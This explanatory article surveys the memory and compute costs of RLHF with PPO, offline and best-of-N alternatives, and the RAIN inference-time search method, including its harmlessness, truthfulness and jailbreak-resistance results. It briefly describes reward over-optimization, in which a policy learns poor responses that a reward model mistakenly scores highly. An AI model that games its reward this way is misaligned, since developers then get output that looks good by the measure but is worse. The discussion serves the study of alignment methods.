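# RAIN, DPO and other simplified alternatives to reinforcement learning for aligning language models

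## What reinforcement learning from human feedback does and what it costs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score well on a learned measure of human preference. Developers apply it after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text on web pages. A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares two models on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, which has only been pretrained, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a plant-breeding treaty and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which its developers trained further with RLHF and related methods, gives Bush's name and dates in office, then stops.

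Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, then on text summarization, and it became widely known with ChatGPT. Standard RLHF keeps four large models in memory and needs newly generated text at every training step. Since 2023, researchers have looked for parts to remove. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on human comparisons without a separate model to score responses. Rewindable auto-regressive inference (RAIN) requires no training and instead searches for a better reply while the model is generating text. How much each method saves depends on what the full pipeline contains and which parts use the most memory and computation.

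### The three stages

The training procedure that later methods simplify dates from March 2022, when OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure's three stages.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which contractors wrote example responses and GPT-3 learned to imitate them one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.

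Next came the reward model, which gives a response a score. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. Every ranking breaks down into preference pairs, each with a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l; nine ranked responses yield 36 pairs. The reward model is itself a language model, with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number r(x, y) for prompt x and response y. Training minimizes, over all pairs,

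−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

This loss is based on the Bradley-Terry model of choice. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the probability that a person prefers response a to response b as σ of a's reward minus b's reward. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if a's reward is one point higher and 88% if it is two points higher. The resulting measure is noisy. In the InstructGPT project, labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by labelers outside their training data.

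In the third stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy: a rule π that assigns probabilities to responses. The objective is

maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's responses. The second is the KL penalty for departing from the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. Small shifts add up over a long response. If the policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more probable than the reference model does, the log ratio for the whole response is about 9.8, and at InstructGPT's β of 0.02 the penalty is about 0.2 points of reward.

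Without that penalty, the policy can learn to produce poor responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. This is over-optimization, in which the reward rises while the quality it was meant to measure falls. The penalty limits over-optimization but does not rule it out.

Lambert points out that SFT teaches a model to reproduce particular tokens, while RLHF works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid. The InstructGPT results support adding the RLHF stage. Labelers preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. However, RLHF lowered scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing pretraining text into the updates reversed most of this drop, but raising β did not.

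Ouyang and colleagues report that SFT for their largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does 10^15 operations a second). The reinforcement learning stage, with pretraining text mixed in, took 60, and the pretraining of GPT-3 had taken 3,640. Reinforcement learning therefore used about twelve times as much compute as SFT, but less than 2% as much as pretraining. These proportions date from 2022, and the later discussion of the Olmo models gives more recent ones. RLHF is also now, in Lambert's description, one component of a wider post-training phase, alongside SFT and reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable rewards, where the reward depends on a check such as whether an answer is correct or a test passes.

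### One step of PPO

The reinforcement learning algorithm of the original pipeline is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It repeats a cycle of four operations.

Reinforcement learning starts with the policy generating a response to each prompt in a batch (512 prompts for InstructGPT). This step uses no human labels.

Next, the reward model gives each finished response a score, and the reference model computes the probability it would have given to each token in the response. PPO uses these to compute a reward for every token. The reward is the KL penalty for that token, plus the reward model's score if the token is the last one.

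A single score for a response of several hundred tokens gives little information about which tokens earned it. PPO therefore estimates an advantage for each token, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected. The expectation comes from the value model, or critic, which predicts the remaining reward at each point in the response. If it predicts 0.6 and the response goes on to collect 1.0, the advantage is 0.4, and PPO makes the token more likely. If it predicts 1.3 instead, the advantage is −0.3, and PPO makes the token less likely. In practice PPO uses generalized advantage estimation, which blends this calculation with shorter-range ones that rely more on the value model's predictions. This reduces noise but makes the result depend on how good the value model is.

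Last comes the update. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximizes

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ).

With ε at 0.2, as in InstructGPT, the objective stops rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond 20% if its advantage is positive, and decreases beyond 20% if its advantage is negative. This keeps one batch of samples from changing the policy too much. The same step also trains the value model to reduce the squared error of its predictions. The new policy then generates the next batch. InstructGPT's training used 256,000 responses over 500 such cycles.

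At its simplest, the reinforcement learning stage needs only a policy and a reward model, according to the chapter *Reinforcement Learning* in the current web edition of Lambert's book. The KL penalty adds a third model, the reference model. PPO adds a fourth, the value model, but later algorithms such as GRPO estimate advantages without it.

### Counting the memory

A model in training takes far more memory than one that only runs. The usual count of bytes per parameter comes from *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting very large models onto many GPUs. It assumes the Adam optimizer and mixed precision, meaning that the model computes with 16-bit numbers while the optimizer keeps 32-bit ones. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) itemizes the same total of 16 bytes: 2 for the weights, 2 for the gradients, 4 for a 32-bit master copy of the weights, and 8 for the two running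 averages that Adam keeps. A frozen model needs only its 16-bit weights, which take 2 bytes per parameter.

For four models of 7 billion parameters each, with a gigabyte as a billion bytes, the sum is as follows.

| Model | What it is for | State | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses; the model that developers deploy | Trained | 16 | 112 GB |
| Value model | Predicts the reward still to come | Trained | 16 | 112 GB |
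| Reference model | Supplies probabilities for the KL penalty | Frozen | 2 | 14 GB |
| Reward model | Scores finished responses | Frozen | 2 | 14 GB |
| Total | | | | 252 GB |

SFT of the same model needs 112 GB by this count. The value model accounts for most of the difference, and dropping both frozen models would save only 28 GB.

Sixteen bytes per parameter is a convention, and other set-ups use more or less. *BAdam* (2024) counts 18 bytes because it assumes 32-bit gradients, which raises the total for PPO to 280 GB. *M+Adam* (2026), a paper on low-precision training, lists a version of Adam that keeps weights, gradients and running averages all in 16 bits. That version uses 8 bytes per parameter, which would lower the total for PPO to 140 GB.

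The assumption that all four models are the same size matters more. InstructGPT used a 175-billion-parameter policy with a reward model and a value model of 6 billion parameters each, partly because training a full-size reward model was unstable. By the 16-byte count, this setup needs about 3,260 GB, of which the value model takes 96 GB. Dropping the value model would have saved 3% of the memory, compared with 44% in the table above.

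The count also leaves out activations, the intermediate results that a model must keep in order to compute gradients. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, estimated the total memory for the 7-billion-parameter Llama model at 220 GB per GPU, with 112 GB for the models, 101 GB for activations and the rest for other stored data. They scaled this estimate up from a smaller model because full PPO did not fit on their eight 80 GB GPUs. Their estimate is not directly comparable to the 252 GB in the table, because their software split the optimizer's data among the eight GPUs. Applying that split to the byte count gives about 105 GB of model data per GPU, close to their 112 GB. Activations can nearly double the memory requirement, even with one response per GPU at a time.

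PPO can be made to use less memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them, so gradients and optimizer data take up almost no memory. With LoRA, Santacroce and colleagues brought PPO down to 68 GB per GPU. They then kept a single base model in memory for all four roles. One set of LoRA matrices turns it into the policy and another turns it into the value model. With both switched off, it serves as the reference and reward model. This cut model data from 53 GB to 16 GB. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the shared version did better than ordinary LoRA-PPO with Llama 7B and worse with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) used a similar scheme to fit four models onto its cluster. Whether a simpler method saves memory compared with PPO therefore depends on which version of PPO is used in the comparison.

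### Where the time goes

Generating the sample responses usually takes up most of PPO's running time. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on an open-source training framework, reports that generation took 80% of training time in a profile of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a share of more than 68.4%.

Generation is slow because a language model produces one token at a time. For each token, the GPU has to load the model's weights from memory again, so the processor spends much of its time waiting. *OPPO* (2025) reports GPU utilization below 40% during generation. Scoring and updating work on finished text, so they can process all its tokens at once. Responses also vary in length, and a few long ones delay the whole batch. In a million real chatbot conversations that Wang and colleagues examined, the median response had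 378 tokens and the 95th percentile was 1,373. They observed one generation instance producing 1,453 tokens a second on 24 responses while another, down to its last response, produced 103.

The share of PPO time spent generating text depends on the software and the model's size. Hu and colleagues timed each stage of PPO on 1,024 prompts in their own framework, OpenRLHF, and in a tuned version of an older one, DeepSpeed-Chat. With 7 billion parameters, generation took 590 of 855 seconds (69%) in DeepSpeed-Chat and 263 of 471 seconds (56%) in OpenRLHF. With 70 billion parameters, the shares were 33% and 50%. OpenRLHF generates text with vLLM, a library built for fast generation, but this takes extra memory because vLLM holds additional copies of the policy's weights.

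Generation's share of training time rises again when responses are long. Models trained to reason at length write thousands of tokens before they answer. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that generation took 84% to 91% of reinforcement learning time when responses could reach 16,000 tokens, and above 95% at 32,000 or more. *SortedRL* (2026) reports up to 70% for the same 16,000-token limit, and *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports at least 50% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. These figures come from reasoning tasks, and many of the runs had no value model, so they do not describe ordinary preference training. But they show that removing models from the training loop does not remove generation, the largest part of the running time, as long as the algorithm needs fresh samples.

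### Sensitivity to tuning

A published training time usually covers one successful run, but with PPO that run may be one of many. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports runs in which the reward dropped suddenly and the model never recovered. The researchers ran each final setting with three random seeds and kept the best model. In their logs, the value model's error rose sharply before the collapse or at the same time, which makes the value model a likely source of the trouble, though the correlation doesn't prove it.

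There are many small remedies. Hu and colleagues list eleven, including normalizing the rewards, starting the value model from the reward model's weights, and freezing the policy at first while the value model learns. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which tried to reproduce OpenAI's earlier summarization work, documents more than twenty details that matter. Some remedies cause new problems. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* got much better results by rescaling the advantages in every batch, but this kept the updates equally large until the end of training, and the model slowly deteriorated. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that scaling and clipping rewards and advantages made training steadier, but warned that some settings that looked stable would probably still collapse in a longer run.

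*Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found in a sweep that the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, had the largest effect of any setting tested. Results improved up to a rate of 10^(−6) and declined beyond it, while the weight of the KL term hardly mattered. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that PPO reached good accuracy sooner with a higher learning rate, but with larger swings during training.

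On well-studied tasks, however, PPO can work without a learning-rate search. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied PPO's learning rate on a summarization task and a dialogue task, and the default of a common software library, 1.4 × 10^(−5), was a good choice on both. But that default is 28 times the rate that Hu and colleagues chose for their policy, so a good value in one set-up is a poor guide to another. Newer papers still report problems with training. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes extensive sweeps of both PPO and GRPO in which some runs stalled or oscillated. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) identifies three repeatable failures of PPO in small models, two of them purely technical: LoRA matrices that silently stop learning, and a number overflow when the program computes the probability ratio ρ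 in 16-bit precision.

Tuning multiplies the compute RLHF needs, because each setting requires its own training run. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of response length in RLHF, reports 32 GPU-hours (one GPU used for one hour) for one PPO model. That run was light, with 200 steps, LoRA, and responses capped at about 156 tokens on two of the study's three datasets. At that rate, trying ten settings would take 320 GPU-hours, or 960 with three seeds for each.

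### Three costs that "cheaper" can mean

Papers on simplified methods often call them cheaper or more efficient, and the word can refer to different bills.

Training memory determines the minimum hardware a developer needs. A method that needs 252 GB cannot run on a single 80 GB card.

Training compute until convergence is the number of GPU-hours that training takes before its quality measure stops improving. It equals the number of steps multiplied by the GPU-hours per step. A method that uses very little compute per step may need more steps, or may level off at a lower quality. The total should also include failed runs and tuning.

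PPO does not itself add to the compute a deployed model uses for each reply. Once training ends, the developer sets aside the value, reward and reference models, and the finished policy takes as much compute to run as the SFT model it came from, apart from any change in the length of its replies. The same is true of DPO and the other methods that change a model's weights.

RAIN is an inference-time alignment method, which changes how a model generates text but leaves its weights as they are. It involves no training, so convergence speed does not apply to it, but every reply takes more compute. Whether this uses less compute overall depends on traffic. If a method saves the 32 GPU-hours of that light PPO run but adds 10 GPU-seconds to each reply, the saving is gone after about 11,500 replies. An experiment with a few hundred prompts would keep most of the saving, while a public service may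 use it up within a day.

### Online data, offline data and best-of-N sampling

PPO trains online, which means every update uses responses that the current policy has just written. Offline training uses a fixed set of responses collected beforehand. Other schedules fall between the two. Feng and colleagues tested DPO with new preference pairs collected after each full pass through the data and, separately, after every step.

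Offline data removes the most time-consuming part of the PPO cycle. Someone generates and labels the responses once, and any number of training runs can reuse them. But the data may become less relevant as the policy changes, because the stored responses look less and less like what it would now write and contain no examples of its new mistakes. *OPPO* measured the effect of using older responses in PPO. Training on responses that were five steps old reduced GPU idle time, but the reward rose more slowly per step and the final model was worse. Five steps is a short delay compared with that of a dataset collected months earlier, perhaps from another model. However, the result concerns PPO, and a loss designed for stored data may not suffer in the same way.

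A project can also sample responses online while relying largely on offline human judgments. InstructGPT's policy generated new responses throughout PPO training, but the human comparisons used to train its reward model were mostly of responses from earlier SFT models.

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model without reinforcement learning. The model draws N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This requires no value model, reference model or tuning of training updates. Two frozen models with 7 billion parameters each need 28 GB for their weights. However, at N = 16, a service must generate and score sixteen responses for each one it sends. The method is also limited to what the unchanged model already tends to write. If a good response turns up once in a thousand draws, a set of sixteen will include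 it only about 1.6% of the time. A developer can instead run best-of-N once over a set of training prompts and fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring responses, which moves the extra computation from inference to training.

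## How RAIN aligns a frozen model by searching and rewinding

RAIN uses one frozen language model to both write and judge a response. The model judges the response while still writing it, and goes back to try another continuation if the first one looks bad, whereas best-of-N sampling judges only complete responses. Li, Wei and colleagues introduced the method in *RAIN* in September 2023 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR the following year.

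In ordinary generation, a token is final once the model chooses it, and every later token builds on it. The first few words largely determine what kind of answer follows, so RAIN checks where an opening leads before committing to it. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the best way to hack someone's computer. The ordinary reply begins with "The best way" and recommends software that records keystrokes. With RAIN, the reply begins with "It's best to avoid" and suggests contacting the computer's owner.

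### The tree and the two loops

RAIN arranges possible continuations in a tree. The root holds the prompt and whatever part of the reply is already final. Each node below the root is a token set, which despite its name is a short run of tokens in order. "Robbing is" could be one node, with "illegal" and "a serious offense" as its children. The program stores four attributes for each node:

- the probability p that the model gave to this run of tokens;
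- the value v, which is the average score of the texts that begin with the node's text;
- the visit count n, which can be a fraction;
- an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text.

The search has an inner loop that explores the tree and an outer loop that commits to text. Each pass through the inner loop has five steps.

1. **Select.** Starting at the root, the program moves to the child with the highest selection score, then to that node's best child, and so on until it reaches a node without children.
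2. **Self-evaluate.** The model reads the conversation up to the end of that node and judges it, which produces a score between −1 and +1.
3. **Update.** The program averages the score into the value of every node on the path and raises their visit counts.
4. **Extend.** The model samples several continuations, and the program attaches them as children of the node.
5. **Rewind.** The search returns to the root and keeps the whole tree for the next pass.

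After enough passes, the outer loop adds the text of the root's most-visited child to the reply. That text is now final and becomes part of the new root. The two loops repeat until the model ends its reply.

Visit counts are more reliable than values here, because a high value may come from a single lucky evaluation. A branch gets many visits only if its value stays high as the search goes deeper.

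### Which branch to try next

The selection score balances two aims: following branches that have done well and trying branches that the search has neglected. For each child it is

v + c · u, where u = p · √N / (1 + n).

N is the total number of visits to the node and its siblings, and the constant c sets the weight given to exploration. Li and colleagues adapted the rule from the PUCT algorithm and set c to 2 in all their experiments.

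Suppose the root has two children. Branch A has a probability of 0.6, and the model has judged it harmful on its only visit, so its value is −1. Branch B has a probability of 0.3, a value of 0 and no visits. Their scores are

A: −1 + 2 × 0.6 × √1 / (1 + 1) = −0.4

B: 0 + 2 × 0.3 × √1 / (1 + 0) = 0.6

The search moves to B, although the model assigns A twice the probability. If every text under B then scores +1, the search stays there for 13 visits. By then A's score has risen to 1.25 because it has gone unvisited, while B's is 1.16, so the search returns to A. If c were 0, the search would never return to A.

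At the start, N is zero, so the formula gives every branch the same score and RAIN begins with the most probable one. Probability influences the whole search because less likely branches get a smaller exploration bonus. Like best-of-N sampling, RAIN is limited to replies that the frozen model could already produce.

Li and colleagues describe the outer loop in two slightly different ways. Their pseudocode always picks the most-visited child, while their explanation treats the visit counts as probabilities for the next piece of text. After 13 visits to B and one to A, a random draw from those probabilities would pick A about 7% of the time.

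### How the model judges its own text

To obtain a score, the program puts the conversation in a prompt that begins "Determine if the assistant's response is harmful" and includes an instruction to consider only the content. The model then chooses between "harmless" and "harmful", which are labeled A and B in one version of the prompt and B and A in the other. "Harmless" counts as +1 and "harmful" as −1, and the score is the average over both versions.

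The swap guards against a preference for one of the letters. A model that answers A regardless of the text scores +1 on one version and −1 on the other. These average to 0, so the preference does not make the search favor the branch.

This prompt is RAIN's only source of human preferences, so a developer can change the goal by rewriting the prompt. For factual questions, Li and colleagues asked the model whether the answer was truthful and told it to count subjective speculation as dishonest. For film reviews, they asked whether the review was positive and added a neutral option.

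Early in a reply, the text may be a fragment such as "To rob", which gives the model little to judge. As the search goes deeper, the model judges longer texts that begin with the same fragment, and the search uses their scores to update the fragment's value. For example, "To rob" ends up with a low value if the search usually continues it as "To rob a bank".

### Sharing scores, adding branches and stopping

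Each judgment takes time, so RAIN applies it to similar branches as well. When a node on the path receives a score s, the program compares the node's embedding with those of its siblings. The embeddings come from Sentence-BERT, a separate pretrained model. If a sibling's similarity m is above a threshold, its value and visit count become

v ← (v·n + γ·m·s) / (n + γ·m) and n ← n + γ·m.

The discount γ is at most 1 and was 0.2 in the experiments. Li and colleagues illustrate the update with "To rob a bank", which scores −1. The node "To rob" then has a value of −1 and one visit. Its sibling "For robbing" has a similarity of 0.5, so with γ at 1 it receives half a visit. Li and colleagues give its new value as −0.5, but their formula gives (0 − 0.5) / (0 + 0.5) = −1.

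Under the formula, an unvisited branch takes on its neighbor's full score, however small the discount γ is. The discount only affects how easily later scores can override the borrowed one. With γ at 0.2, a borrowed score of −1 counts as a tenth of a visit, so one real score of +1 would raise the weighted average to 0.82.

Sometimes all the children of a node are bad and nearly identical in meaning, so choosing among them doesn't help. When the children's values are low and their embeddings vary little, RAIN has the model sample an additional child.

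Each of these features helps, but none is essential. Li and colleagues tested them on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-chat model, using prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. With the full method, 19% of the attempts succeeded. The figure rose to 22% without the similarity update, 25% when they also removed the added children, and 27% when they also set c to 0.

The inner loop stops once it has completed a minimum number of passes and the most-visited child has a value above a set threshold, or when it reaches a maximum number of passes. If it reaches the maximum without meeting the threshold, the outer loop still adds the most-visited child, even if the model has judged it harmful. RAIN has no separate rule for refusing requests, so it refuses only if the model writes a refusal and the search selects it.

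### What RAIN removes

RAIN needs no preference data, reward model, value model or reference model, and it computes no gradients and changes no weights. It uses the model's own judgments immediately, to guide the reply in progress. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) also replaces human judgments with a model's, but it uses them to train a reward model and then the policy, so it still needs a set of prompts and a training run.

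RAIN's stopping rule ends the search for one piece of one reply, and nothing carries over to the next conversation, so RAIN has no convergence to speed up. In the experiments on larger models, searching again for every reply made generation take about four times as long.

RAIN needs 14 GB of memory for the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 252 GB for PPO. Li and colleagues also claim that RAIN uses the same amount of memory as ordinary inference, but they base this on the method's design and report no measurements.

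The claim is close to correct, but it omits the memory needed for Sentence-BERT and the search tree. Models of Sentence-BERT's type commonly have around a hundred million parameters, which take up about 0.2 GB at 16 bits. The tree's text, counts and embeddings take up a few kilobytes per node.

The larger item could be the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for each token so that the model need not process that token again. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the cache takes about half a megabyte per token at 16 bits, so keeping it for a tree of 10,000 tokens would need roughly 5 GB on top of the 14 GB for the weights. A program can also delete these results and recompute them when the search returns to a branch, which saves memory but takes more time. In either case, RAIN fits on hardware that could not train the same model. The code that accompanies *RAIN* can run four processes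 on a machine with eight GPUs, with two GPUs per process.

### Harmlessness and the quality of the judge

The main experiment used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, which contains sensitive questions that may draw harmful replies. Li and colleagues generated replies with and without RAIN and used GPT-4 to judge which were harmless. They also generated 500 ordinary replies to each prompt and had the model select the best one, and they compared the models' judgments of harm with GPT-4's. The table combines these results for the models with published figures.

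| Model | Harmless, ordinary reply | Harmless, own choice from 500 | Harmless, RAIN | Accuracy of self-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 64.4% | 64.4% | 69.3% | 52% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 81.2% | 81.7% | 86.6% | 52% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 91.1% | not reported | 98.3% | 61% |
| LLaMA 30B | 82.2% | 88.1% | 97.0% | 81% |

RAIN cut harmful replies by about five-sixths on LLaMA 30B but by only about a seventh on LLaMA 7B. On two smaller GPT-neo models (1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters), it did no better than ordinary generation. Li and colleagues give no error margins, so part of the five-point gains at 7 billion parameters could be due to chance.

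RAIN also made small models slightly less helpful, but this effect faded in larger models. Helpfulness matters in this test because many of RAIN's harmless replies are refusals. For example, when a user asks for a music producer's home address, the model ordinarily gives an address, but with RAIN it claims not to have it and points the user to his official website.

The difference between small and large models tracks how accurately they evaluate their own outputs. In the original LLaMA family, self-evaluation was 52% accurate with 7 billion parameters, 60% with 13 billion, 81% with 30 billion and 84% with 65 billion. In the LLaMA-2 family, it was 52% accurate with 7 billion, 61% with 13 billion and 98% with 70 billion. With two possible answers, 52% is barely better than guessing. Li and colleagues justify self-evaluation partly by citing earlier work in which a model's feedback was as good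 as a person's, but their own measurements show that this does not hold for small models.

Accuracy also depends on how many of the judged replies were harmful. GPT-4 rated 81% of LLaMA-2 7B's ordinary replies harmless, so on a sample with that mixture, a judge that always answered "harmless" would be right 81% of the time. A high figure such as 98% is therefore hard to interpret unless harmful replies made up a good part of the test.

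The comparison with 500 samples shows that a poor judge can miss harmless replies even when many are available. LLaMA 7B's own choice was no better than a single random reply, as one would expect from a judge that is nearly guessing. If 64% of its single replies are harmless, a set of 500 should contain harmless replies to most prompts, and a good judge would find them. Li and colleagues suggest that random sampling fails because the number of possible replies is immense, but that explanation does not fit LLaMA 7B very well.

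RAIN gained five points with that same judge, perhaps because it averages many verdicts before choosing any text. If 101 independent verdicts were each 52% likely to be correct, their majority would be correct about 66% of the time. At 61% each, the majority would be correct about 99% of the time. This would help explain why RAIN did so well with LLaMA-2 13B, whose single verdicts are also weak. Verdicts on texts with the same opening are not independent, however, so the real benefit must be smaller. Averaging also can't correct a mistake the model makes every time. If the model judges a certain kind of harmful text to be harmless, the search will lead towards that text.

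### Other tests, and the comparison with RLHF

Li and colleagues repeated the harmlessness test with human judges, using replies from LLaMA-2 13B. Ten people who had not written the paper rated the replies in shuffled order. They judged 89.5% of the ordinary replies and 96.6% of the RAIN replies harmless. GPT-4 rated slightly more of both sets harmless, but the improvement was almost the same, at 7.1 percentage points for the human judges and 7.2 for GPT-4. The result for this model is therefore unlikely to depend on some peculiarity of GPT-4.

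RAIN raised LLaMA-2-chat 13B's share of truthful answers from 69.2% to 74.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch models repeating common falsehoods. Nearly all the answers remained informative. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models scored the answers. LLaMA-2-chat had already been through alignment training, so RAIN can add to the effect of other alignment methods.

The sample answers are more mixed than the totals. Without RAIN, the model denies that all mammals are vertebrates and cites the platypus, while with RAIN it correctly answers that they are. When asked about the effects of a circle of salt, the model without RAIN describes protection from negative energies. With RAIN, it rejects the idea that the circle is magical but also states that salt cannot form circles.

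RAIN worked much better with small models when the task was to continue the opening of an IMDB film review in a positive tone. The share of positive continuations rose from 62.1% to 82.1% for LLaMA 7B, which had gained only five points on harmlessness. It rose from 72.5% to 94.4% for Alpaca 7B and from 64.4% to 89.1% for Vicuna 7B, two versions of LLaMA that other developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. This is likely because a small model can recognize a favorable review more reliably than a harmful reply, although Li and colleagues did not measure its accuracy on reviews.

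RAIN also made models more resistant to automated attacks on their safety training, but Li and colleagues claim this only for static attacks, which don't adapt to RAIN.

The RAIN paper compares the method with RLHF and RLAIF once, on the harmlessness of LLaMA 30B, and describes RAIN's results as "comparable, if not superior". The evidence is a single chart, with one learning rate for each training stage. The reinforcement learning stage used 1.4 × 10^(−5), the same software default that worked well in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*. Since PPO can be sensitive to its settings, a better-tuned run might have done better. The chart also covers only harmlessness, the one goal in RAIN's prompt, while RLHF usually has to serve helpfulness and other aims too. The result makes RAIN a credible way to reduce harmful replies from this model, but it does not show that RAIN can replace RLHF in general.

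Li and colleagues tested only models from 2023 or earlier. Most of their harmlessness tests used pretrained models without safety training, which had plenty of room to improve. They did not run Vicuna on the HH dataset because it already scored close to the maximum. Newer chat models may have little to gain on such questions, but those that judge text more accurately could make the search work better on harder ones.

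### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis gave Li and colleagues the idea that a frozen model could align itself. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities during pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which formats to use with people. Li and colleagues reason that if alignment only selects among responses a model can already write, it should not require changing the weights.

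To test the hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reinforcement learning. In comparisons on 300 prompts, people rated its responses equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%.

The safety results were weaker, and the fine-tuned model was not reliably harmless despite its pleasant conversational style. Its training set contained only 13 examples that refused or partly refused a request. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when that intent was implicit.

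Zhou and colleagues changed the model's weights, so their experiment shows that a little training data can be enough, not that a model needs no training. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024) provide evidence closer to RAIN's case in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They kept the weights of pretrained models frozen and got the models to follow instructions by putting an explanation and some examples in the prompt.

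Later work found limits to the hypothesis. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, multi-step questions and instruction following. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples. Reasoning errors kept falling with more data, and accuracy followed a power law in the number of examples. The researchers concluded that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

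One of their comparisons is also relevant to using language models as judges. They trained Llama-3 8B on the 1,000 general examples from *LIMA* and, separately, on 1,000 mathematics problems. The general model solved 14.7% of test problems and the mathematics model 46.5%, but GPT-4o preferred the general model's answers 84.4% of the time because they read more like a chatbot's. A search that relied on such a judge would improve an answer's style but leave its mathematics wrong.

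The evidence is more favorable for safety. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates what a pretrained model can gain from retraining only its output layer, which turns internal results into token probabilities. This was enough to match aligned models on safety and toxicity, but not on school mathematics or TruthfulQA. RAIN's results fit this pattern, with a gain of 15 points in harmlessness for LLaMA 30B and 5 points in truthfulness for LLaMA-2-chat 13B. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two models differ and had different starting points.

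Part of the disagreement comes from the vague wording of the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace it with a quantity. For a task T, a target performance δ and a model with weights θ, the complexity is

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : program P, with access to θ, scores at least δ on T }.

Alignment is superficial in this sense if a short program is enough to get good performance from a pretrained model. The program can contain a prompt, training data or additional weights, so its length can be used to compare RAIN-like methods with fine-tuning. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest such program, but any program that works sets an upper limit on it.

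Some of these limits are very low. A program of 4,358 bits, just over half a kilobyte, raised the pretrained Olmo3 32B model's score on school mathematics problems to 72.2%. Without help, the pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3 7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations.

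Methods that leave the weights frozen produced the shortest programs but only modest gains, while the longest programs, which stored additional weights, performed best. SmolLM3, a pretrained model with 3 billion parameters, needed a program of about 6.2 GB to reach its best performance in mathematics. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues caution that post-training had included the training data for both the mathematics and the instruction-following benchmarks, which may account for part of this. They also dispute using the output layer to test what is superficial, because retraining it produced neither short programs nor high accuracy.

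None of their tasks measures harmlessness, so they do not test RAIN's main result directly. RAIN is consistent with the hypothesis in that it adds very little information to a model, just a search procedure and an instruction of around 200 characters about harm. But their definition counts only the length of the program, not how long it runs, and RAIN's short program has to search a new tree for every reply.

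## What RAIN costs in use and which methods followed it

RAIN's measured reply times range from about 4 times to more than 20 times the ordinary time. Several later methods also leave the model's weights frozen but do less computation per reply, or use the extra computation differently.

### Two measurements of the delay

Li and colleagues timed RAIN on three pretrained models with questions from the HH dataset. It took 4.36 times as long as ordinary generation on LLaMA 30B, 3.95 times on LLaMA 65B and 3.78 times on LLaMA-2 70B. They note that the overhead shrinks as models become safer. The stopping rule would explain this, because a model that usually writes harmless text reaches the required score in fewer passes.

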